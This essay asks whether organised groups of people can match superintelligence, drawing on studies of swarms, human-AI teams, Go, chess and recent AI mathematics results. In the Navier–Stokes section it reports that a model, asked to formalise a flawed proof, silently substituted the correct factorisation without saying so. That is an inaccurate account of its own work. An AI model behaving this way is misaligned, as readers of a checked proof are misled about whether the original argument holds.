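The machine can read every opinion and reply to each in seconds, whereas a human mediator with a thousand participants would need weeks.

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg claims much more for his company's version, a "conversational swarm" that he presents as a possible route to collective superintelligence. Unanimous AI divides a large group into conversations of about five people. An AI agent in each conversation identifies the main arguments and passes them to an agent in another, which presents them to the people there. Ideas can therefore spread through the whole group while each person follows only a handful of others.

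The evidence is an experiment in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) that used Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. People who took the test alone got 45.6 per cent right, while groups of about 35 using the company's platform got 80.5 per cent. The paper converts this difference into a rise of 28 IQ points, from average to the top 3 per cent.

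The comparison with individuals makes this sound more impressive than it is. Each question has eight possible answers, so if a third of the people choose the right one and the rest scatter their votes among the others, a simple vote gets the question right. Some of the improvement needs no conversation or AI. A fair test would compare the swarm with a vote among similar people and with an ordinary discussion of the same length. Each group also produces only one answer per question, so a study with a few groups of 35 has far fewer independent results than participants. The company that sells the platform ran the study, and outside researchers would need to repeat it with many groups.

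Even if the whole gain is real, a score in the top 3 per cent means about one person in 33 does as well alone. A group of 35 would on average contain one such person. So the result is consistent with a group learning to listen to its best member, which is useful but falls well short of superintelligence.

### When people and AI do better together

Cui and Yasseri write that people and AI have complementary abilities and can together outperform either alone. That is certainly possible. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether it usually happens by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

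On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding AI helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
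| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person overrules it on 15 of them. If the AI was right on ten of those and wrong on five, the pair ends up with 85. The person helps only if they are right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. Someone who is worse than the AI at the task overall often can't tell when to overrule it, though bird experts apparently could.

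Results were better for creative tasks, such as writing or drawing, than for decisions. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the experiments all appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most people had used a good language model.

In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and organisers began doing so a few years later. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in each position. For several years such teams could beat the best programs, but the programs then improved until a human partner could add little.

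Medicine may be going the same way. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) asked doctors to improve on its models' answers to health questions. They could improve on the answers of models from September 2024, but not on those of models from April 2025, seven months later. However, OpenAI made both the models and the test, and doctors do much more than write answers.

People may keep their advantage longer on work that takes weeks and whose aims change along the way. By Anthropic's own ratings, for example, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. Skill at working with AI seems to differ from skill at the task. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann studied 667 people and found that those who were better at working out what others know and want got more out of an AI partner but did no better alone.

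A person and a machine together therefore seem to outperform either alone only when the person knows something the machine doesn't and knows when it matters. As AI improves, there are fewer things that only the person knows. This need not be bad for humanity as a whole, since people can let the machine do what it does better. But the gain then comes from the machine and has little to do with organising people better.

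### Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike

AI also changes what people think of when they work without it. Go is the clearest case of people learning from a machine that had overtaken them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades. After AlphaGo and its successors appeared, it rose clearly, and players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before.

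Because a program judged the play, players could raise their scores just by memorising what programs do. That probably explains part of the improvement, especially in the opening. The essayist Henrik Karlsson reports an estimate from the same research that about 60 per cent of the improvement came from moves that differed from the program's choice, which suggests that players had understood something and not merely copied the program. Play by a machine that had not learned from human masters also showed that some moves were good despite generations of masters teaching otherwise.

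But a historically new move can still be common among today's players. An early corner invasion that teachers once discouraged became standard within a few years of AlphaGo, as professionals everywhere studied similar programs. Human players as a group got better at Go, but they may also have become more alike.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask a language model for one idea or for up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had AI help rated those by writers offered five ideas about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful (roughly, more suitable for publication) than those written alone. The less creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained little or nothing. Although the average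 story improved, the stories written with AI help were more similar to one another. Because the stories were so short and the ideas came from one model, the size of the effect may not carry over to novelists who use several models and have ideas of their own.

The loss would matter more in science, where variety helps a community find what none of its members would have looked for. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their own projects more than a year earlier. But across the sciences, research that used AI covered a roughly 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per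 cent less.

The personal advantages are probably exaggerated, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories are more likely to take up a new tool. The narrowing could have a similar cause. AI works best where there are plenty of data, so it may attract people to topics that were already crowded. Most of the papers also used older machine learning, and nobody yet knows whether language models will have the same effect. A 5 per cent loss of range could easily be worth accepting if scientists made many more discoveries within what remained, but not if the missing topics would have led to something as important as quantum mechanics.

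One of Hao's co-authors, the sociologist James Evans, has suggested using AI to do the opposite. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports a talk in which he described programs that read scientific papers and predict which materials have useful properties. Adding information about who had written papers together raised the programs' accuracy by 100 to 300 per cent. But they were best at predicting what researchers were about to discover anyway, which is of limited use.

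Evans therefore reversed the aim and looked for ideas that seemed plausible but that nobody was likely to have, given what scientists were working on and whom they knew. The programs still produced promising hypotheses, so scientists had apparently missed some good ideas. Scientists would still have to test these hypotheses. They would also have to avoid all following the same program, or they would soon crowd into the same neglected area.

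## Whether more minds can stand in for better minds

Better organisation has made groups of people more accurate by tens of per cent, which is nowhere near superintelligence. The groups may have been too small and their methods too crude, in which case humanity could get what it wants from superintelligence by growing and organising itself. Or ordinary minds may be unable to do some of the things a much better mind could, however many of them work together, and somebody would have to build the better mind.

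### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that no AI or extraterrestrial could understand something that people inherently cannot. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he starts from the fact that a brain is a universal computer in Turing's sense, limited only by speed and memory, both of which people can increase. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, Deutsch says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", who can reach any explanation that another being could.

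Patel asked whether this applies to everyone. By his figures, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans read too poorly to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they lack only the right software, meaning knowledge and ways of thinking that they could acquire in a different culture. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, which suggests that people's hardware differs. Deutsch replied that parents might be unconsciously responding to some trait the twins share.

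That is possible, but Deutsch can use the same reply to explain away almost any failure to learn, so it is hard to see what would count as evidence against his view. His argument also has a gap, because a universal computer can run any program it is given, but a person who wants a new explanation has to find it first.

Deutsch's claim is about what one person could eventually understand, and extending it to crowds requires a further argument. A crowd can easily supply more memory, but it can make up for a lack of time only if its members can split up the work. If each step depends on the one before, a thousand people working for a year are a poor substitute for one person working for a thousand years.

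### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach allows a compromise, because each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A crowd of engineers might never prove a particular theorem themselves but still build a machine that does.

This is plausible for Bostrom's superintelligences because he assumes they greatly outperform anything that exists now, presumably including today's engineers. For present-day humanity, it is a forecast. Indirect reach also takes time. A civilisation that needs 50 years to build a better mind can't use it against an epidemic that ends in two.

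*Superintelligence 5* includes an argument that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, since it doesn't have to divide the work or explain things to colleagues. Groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could learn each specialism in turn. If designing an airliner takes 500 years of training, a mind running a thousand times faster than a person's could complete it in six months, provided it didn't have to wait for practical experience.

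### Chimpanzees and physics

Even a trillion chimpanzees would not discover physics, because they lack a mental ability that adding more chimpanzees can't supply. People may also lack some mental ability, in which case no number of people could do everything that a mind with that ability could do.

*Superintelligence FAQ* makes this point with an illustrative scale that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, a village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. The idea is that all humans are close together on any scale that includes other animals, and that the step from the average person to Einstein took no evolution, just random variation. It would be a strange coincidence if the highest possible intelligence were just above that of the cleverest person so far.

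The astronomer Martin Rees makes a similar argument. Apes can't understand quantum mechanics, so Rees thinks there may be truths that people can't understand, whatever they add to their brains. Deutsch replies that any special brain part works by sending signals and releasing chemicals. He argues that an artificial device could compute the same signals, and a person fitted with it would gain the missing ability. Deutsch may well be right, but a person with such a device no longer has an ordinary mind.

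Deutsch also denies that minds fall along a scale. He thinks a mind either can create explanations or can't, and that people already can. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it in enough detail. Patel brought up a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. If that is a limited form of creativity, human creativity might have limits too. Deutsch attributed the cat's behaviour to a very sophisticated program in its genes and said that a cat can't tell a story.

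It is also unclear how much of the gap between chimpanzees and people lies in the individual brain. Bostrom points to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who are far more capable than apes without belonging to a large modern society. But even an isolated band inherits knowledge from many earlier generations, as a comment on *Superintelligence 5* points out. Perhaps the crucial difference was that people became good enough at copying each other for knowledge to build up. If so, that was a single threshold, and there may not be another above it. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore good evidence that numbers can't make up for every missing ability, but weaker evidence that people lack an ability of that kind.

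### Insights that need one mind

AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. Nobody can test this, and Einstein had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry he needed. But somebody had to see that gravity and geometry belonged together, and a person can notice that two ideas fit only if they know both.

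People can keep only about four or five things in mind at once. Suppose an insight depends on putting ideas in the right order, and one person can consider all 120 orders of five ideas. Nine ideas have 362,880 possible orders, so 3,024 people could cover them by taking 120 each. With 15 ideas, the same method would take about 11 billion people, more than there are. A mind that could take in all 15 at once might simply see the answer. Real thinkers don't try every order, but the example shows how quickly the number of people needed to match a modestly better mind can exceed the world's population.

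Better methods have the same effect. Comparing every pair of names in a list of a million takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting the list by merging shorter sorted lists, a method John von Neumann worked out in 1945, takes about 20 million. So 25,000 people using the first method would only just keep up with one person using the second. With a billion names, keeping up would take about 17 million people.

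However, von Neumann had to find the method only once, and now everyone can use it. A large population is therefore useful partly because it is more likely to contain somebody like him. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them at any time.

MegaEarth's geniuses may not be much cleverer than Earth's. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of Earth's 7 billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of MegaEarth's population, which is a million times larger, is about 8.2. People on MegaEarth would also have to recognise their geniuses. Phil Goetz, discussing the book in *Superintelligence 5*, suggests that the world may already have 10,000 composers better than Mozart, but that people can't recognise that many. Other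 readers thought the bigger problem was that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

### A language model by hand

A commenter on AISafety.info doubts that Einstein's kind of thinking has to happen in one head. The commenter suggests that many ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, could together emulate a greater one. People could certainly emulate a language model, since it consists entirely of arithmetic.

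If all 8 billion people each did one step of arithmetic every ten seconds, humanity would do 800 million steps a second. A model with 50 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 100 billion steps, to produce one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one). At that rate, humanity could do the arithmetic for one word-piece in 125 seconds and for a thousand in about 35 hours.

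These figures leave out the time people would need to pass numbers to each other and the order in which they must do the work. In 125 seconds each person does only 12 or 13 steps, but a model has many layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before. Suppose there are 50 layers, each with four sums of 8,000 terms to do one after another. Each sum takes one round of multiplication and 13 rounds of addition, in which people add the terms in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. That makes 2,800 rounds, or nearly eight hours per word-piece. A thousand word-pieces would take almost 11 months, because people have to finish each one before starting the next. They could average one every 125 seconds only by working on more than 200 texts at once.

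They would also make mistakes. Someone in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* had once acted out a simple computer by hand in a class, and thought even a massive team would find it hard. If people got one step in 20 wrong, the calculation for a single word-piece would contain five billion errors. If 39 people did each step separately and took the majority answer, the chance of even one wrong step in the whole text would be less than 3 per cent, provided their mistakes were independent and nobody miscounted the votes. Counting the votes would slow the work further.

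People with pencils could, in principle, produce anything a language model can by doing its arithmetic by hand, if they had long enough. This supports the view that enough ordinary minds can do what a better one does. But they would be working as parts of a machine, and their intelligence would hardly matter, because they wouldn't need to understand what they produced. The text might be a proof in a language none of them could read, and nobody could tell from their own few sums what it was about.

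Somebody would also have to supply the model's trained numbers, because without them even perfect arithmetic would produce nothing useful. Training a model takes roughly six steps per adjustable number for each word-piece of training text. For a trillion word-pieces, that is 3 × 10²³ steps, which would take all of humanity about 12 million years by hand. Another participant in the same discussion imagined giving a monkey an immensely fast computer. The monkey might want unlimited bananas, but it wouldn't know how to use the computer to get them.

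Emulating a person would be slower. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure comes from comparing the retina with computer programs that do a similar job, and the higher one from counting the brain's connections and the signals they carry. If 8 billion people together carried out 800 million steps a second, they would need between 35 hours and four years to emulate one second of one person's thinking.

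### Weyl's claim that superintelligence already exists

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks people are wrong to wait for superintelligence because religions, corporations, markets and democracies are already superintelligences. He made this argument in a 2025 talk at Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*. He counts these institutions as superintelligences because they have "capabilities that humans do not have on their own", according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He also cares more about whether a system monitors itself and responds to new information than about whether it does a task as a person would.

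One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories introduced after the Second World War. Managers gave workers information about the rest of the production process, and the workers could then find better ways to do their own part. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so the managers had to judge what each one most needed to know.

Weyl also stresses common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Suppose a thousand people all oppose a mayor, but each will protest only if sure that 500 others will come. If they keep their opinions private, nobody protests. One public meeting could lead all of them to protest, even though nobody has learned anything new about the mayor. In a later lecture, summarised by the Columbia Data Science Institute, Weyl described how China's government floods social media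 with distractions to stop people forming such shared understanding. He contrasted this with a platform in Taiwan that groups users by their views and highlights posts that different groups agree on.

These examples show that organisation can greatly change what the same people can do. Whether the result counts as superintelligence depends almost entirely on the definition. Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

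| Standard for superintelligence | Does a large corporation meet it? |
|---|---|
| Has capabilities that no person has alone (Weyl) | Yes |
| Is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (Bostrom, 1998) | No, because it isn't a single intellect and does worse than a person in many fields |
| Vastly outperforms every existing system across many general domains (Bostrom's later standard for collectives) | No, because it is one of the existing systems |

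Weyl's standard is very easy to meet. Six people can carry a piano that none of them could carry alone, and most project teams would meet the standard even if it covered only intellectual work. Weyl seems to want more than this, since he invites people to "become a collectively self-aware global superintelligence". They would have little need to do so if existing institutions were good enough.

His best defence is that he is advising engineers, and his advice could be good whatever "superintelligence" means. He argues that if engineers think of AI as a separate mind that will one day overtake people, they will build systems that get too little human feedback to stay stable and are too cut off from real work to be useful.

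### What corporations lack

Arbital compares corporations with a hypothetical superintelligent AI in much more detail, without discussing Weyl. It accepts that corporations far outperform individuals at work they can divide, such as designing aircraft, but argues they fall short in other ways.

One limit is speed. A corporation can do many things at once, but no single chain of thought runs faster than the people in it. As AISafety.info puts it, no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react at once, but only as fast as any other person would. The company contributes training and procedures that it worked out months or years earlier. Good preparation can make a slow organisation respond quickly, but only to events that somebody expected.

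Corporations are also inconsistent. Their strategy is often worse than what their cleverest employee could devise, and outsiders can often see a better one. Managers also have their own interests. Even if killing a rival's chief executive would benefit a company, the people who arranged it would risk prison while others collected much of the profit. Arbital makes an exception for the share prices of large companies, which often fall as soon as the company does something stupid. So markets, which are also on Weyl's list, can be much better at evaluating a firm's decisions than the firm itself, but they can't carry out a plan. Inconsistency also makes corporations less dangerous, because most directors would refuse a plan that made money by killing everyone, including themselves.

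The most important difference between a corporation and an AI may be that a corporation can't rewrite its basic components, human brains. An AI might be able to improve its own code and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Corporations rarely try even modest improvements to how they reason collectively. For example, very few have set up internal prediction markets, possibly because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

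Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the intelligent system being software. If organisations are already more capable than individuals, they should be able to design better organisations, which could design better ones still. Yet no corporation has had an intelligence explosion, and a participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that anyone who expects one from AI but not from organisations needs to explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that an organisation's components, human minds, are fixed. Another is that rivals copy any good idea before its inventor gets far ahead, but that only explains why no single company took over, not why companies didn't improve explosively together.

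Corporations have already replaced a lot of human thinking with account books, computers and now AI. A company that handed most of its work to AI could escape many of the limits on Arbital's list, but only by replacing its people.

Some writers use the similarity between corporations and AI to dismiss worries about AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in an essay for BuzzFeed that when Silicon Valley's leaders imagine an AI that pursues its goal at any cost, they are really describing capitalism. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted much of the comparison. He wrote that the people who make up Facebook know that friendships outside the internet matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and that an AI might be similar. But he objected to using the comparison as evidence that the AI would not be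 dangerous, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power stations doesn't mean nobody will ever build a fusion power station.

Alexander's objection also applies to Weyl's claim. Even if corporations and markets are superintelligences, people might still build a machine far more capable than any of them. Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread an essay that was mainly about capitalism, but his objection holds even if they were right.

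## Machines that learn from humanity's record

The machines that might one day outdo corporations and markets have learned mostly from people. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion word-pieces. Someone reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 years to finish that much text. Millions of people wrote it, each contributing only a tiny fraction. Language models therefore depend directly on collective intelligence, since people had to build up the written record before a machine could learn from it.

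It is less obvious whether a machine made like this can do anything that the people who wrote its training text could not.

### A new kind of library

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these models to earlier inventions, such as writing and printing, that let people use what others had learned. It argues that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents.

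In a fuller explanation on his website, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, argues that knowledge can pass from one mind to another only through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration (Shalizi, 2025). A cultural technology changes how this happens. Writing let people learn from the dead, and a language model, which Shalizi calls "a new form of information retrieval", lets them get an answer drawn from thousands of documents without finding or reading any of them.

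In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense a lot of information into a form people can act on. The economist Friedrich Hayek's example was the price of tin. When it rises, manufacturers use less tin without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

The description of a language model as a cultural technology, like a library, fits well when someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, but it works less well as a limit on what the models can do. A library can't answer a question that none of its books answers, but we need experiments to find out whether a language model can answer one that its training data doesn't. Something can also be both a cultural technology and an agent, as a human teacher is.

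### Outplaying the players it learned from

*Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, uses chess to test whether a model that learns to predict people's moves can play better than they do. The researchers trained models only on lists of moves from online games. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, another from players rated up to 1,300, and a third from players rated up to 1,500.

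The first two models reached ratings of around 1,500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,500 scores about 95 per cent against one rated 1,000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. The third model did not clearly beat its sources.

The improvement comes from how the model chooses a move. It gives every possible move a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. The program replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that half of the players in some position choose the best move, 30 per cent choose a poor one and 20 per cent choose a terrible one:

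| Move | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 50% | 66% | 99.4% |
| Poor | 30% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Terrible | 20% | 11% | about 0.01% |

At a low temperature, the model nearly always plays the most common move. This amounts to a majority vote among the players, and it removes mistakes for the same reason that majority voting does in Condorcet's jury theorem.

The researchers' proof assumes that every player faces the same positions and supplies the same share of the data, and that the model has learned their combined behaviour perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the model's average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. At a temperature close to zero, the model beats the best player if the most common moves are better, on average, than that player's.

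This can happen even with one player, if that player usually finds the right move but sometimes makes mistakes. It can also happen when players are good at different things. Suppose one player always finds the best move in the opening and otherwise picks at random from 20 moves, while another does the same in the endgame. In an opening position, the best move gets 52.5 per cent of the probability, with 50 points from the first player and 2.5 from the second player's random picks. The model then plays openings like the first player and endgames like the second, and beats both.

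Like any majority vote, the method fails when most players make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues think the third model did not improve because its data had too little variety. They also say they have no evidence that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning rather than removing errors.

### Combining what different people know

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds two other ways for a model to outdo its sources. It can learn which source to rely on for each subject, or combine facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could. The researchers tested both using simulated experts who each knew part of an invented network of facts. Greater variety among the experts helped the model outdo them.

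Combining known facts can produce discoveries. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected their findings and suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil. A small trial later supported his suggestion.

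There must be many more connections like this. If science has 10,000 specialisms, there are about 50 million pairs of them. Hardly anyone knows more than a few specialisms well, but a language model learns something about all of them. So imitation does not limit a model to what any one person knows, or even to conclusions that people have already reached.

But a model that only imitates is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long argument. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, an argument of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of being entirely right. To go much further, the model needs some way to check which of its arguments are right.

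### Learning from results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed a way for machines to go far beyond what people already know. They argued that developers had already used most of the best human text, and that imitating people could not take a machine that far. A machine trained to imitate the thinkers of a few centuries ago, for example, would have explained the world with Newton's mechanics. To get to quantum mechanics, it would have needed to make predictions and see them fail.

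Silver and Sutton want machines to learn from the results of their own actions. A developer has a model attempt a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with harder problems. They prefer measured results to people's opinions because people may reject an untested idea that is better than it looks.

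If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a model that makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from. If only one in a trillion succeeds, the model will probably never find one. Human text still matters because it makes the model good enough to succeed occasionally. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, but the game's rules are short enough to fit on a page.

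Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that does mathematics in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then produced about 100 million more by trial and error.

Mathematics suits learning from results unusually well, because the results can be checked quickly and very reliably. If this method lets machines go beyond what people know, that should show first in mathematics.

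### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

Announcements like this are hard to interpret. Terence Tao has pointed out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped.

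*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to avoid these problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that any solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no human help or internet connection, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 papers.

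OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. A full run costs about $20,000, so each solution cost about $10,000 including failed attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings, and its total rose to five solved problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved its first two problems every time it tried, but needed three attempts each to solve two others. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

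One of the five problems dates from 1931 and is the first on Bloom's website. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had got the largest number down to about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the percentage can be made as small as anyone likes if n is large enough. The two successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384, too much to count towards the benchmark score.

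A checker that the Lean developers built to resist cheating confirmed all five solutions. People contributed the existing literature, Bloom's choice of problems and the Lean statements, which had been written or reviewed by humans. The score may understate Astra's ability, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before finishing the proof in Lean, particularly if it first has to prove standard results that nobody has written in Lean yet.

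The benchmark also tests only whether a model can answer questions, not whether it can pose them, as Erdős was famous for doing. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work finding the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

Progress since August has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

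### The Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI had already announced a much more famous result on 8 September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. Nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach an infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

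The institute's official description gives four versions of the problem, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system proved C and D. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

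About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem together and found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that a customer would have paid about $22 million for the 130 billion word-pieces the agents produced.

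People contributed more to this result than to the Erdős solutions. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

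Mathematicians had also been getting close. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that mathematicians were trading rumours about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and that the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

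The system solved a problem that the whole community had failed to solve, but nobody knows how much longer the community would have needed. A result that people would have found a year later is much weaker evidence of superhuman ability than one they would never have found.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean confirms that a proof's code establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this statement expresses the problem they care about. If they want to learn from the written proof, they have to check it separately, because it may not match the code.

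In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code don't match. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the code uses five and proves a weaker result. In another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

The researchers show how this can happen with a much easier example. Someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and supports this by factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean, it used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

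Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). One valid proof is enough to test what machines can do. The mismatch between the code and the written proof matters more to mathematicians who want to use the methods in the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it "doesn't teach us much" in its present form.

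### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is roughly one family for every 11 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service, and far less than the Navier–Stokes proof.

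OpenAI's AI-written math papers claim, among other results, to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, and to answer a 1940s question about operator algebras. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published its reasoning summaries and the number of problems attempted, but not its prompts. An independent advisory group of mathematicians helped plan the release but did not endorse the results.

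Many, but not all, of the proofs come with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are about 2 per cent of the 722 papers, but the true error rate could be higher, since nobody could have read them all carefully in a day.

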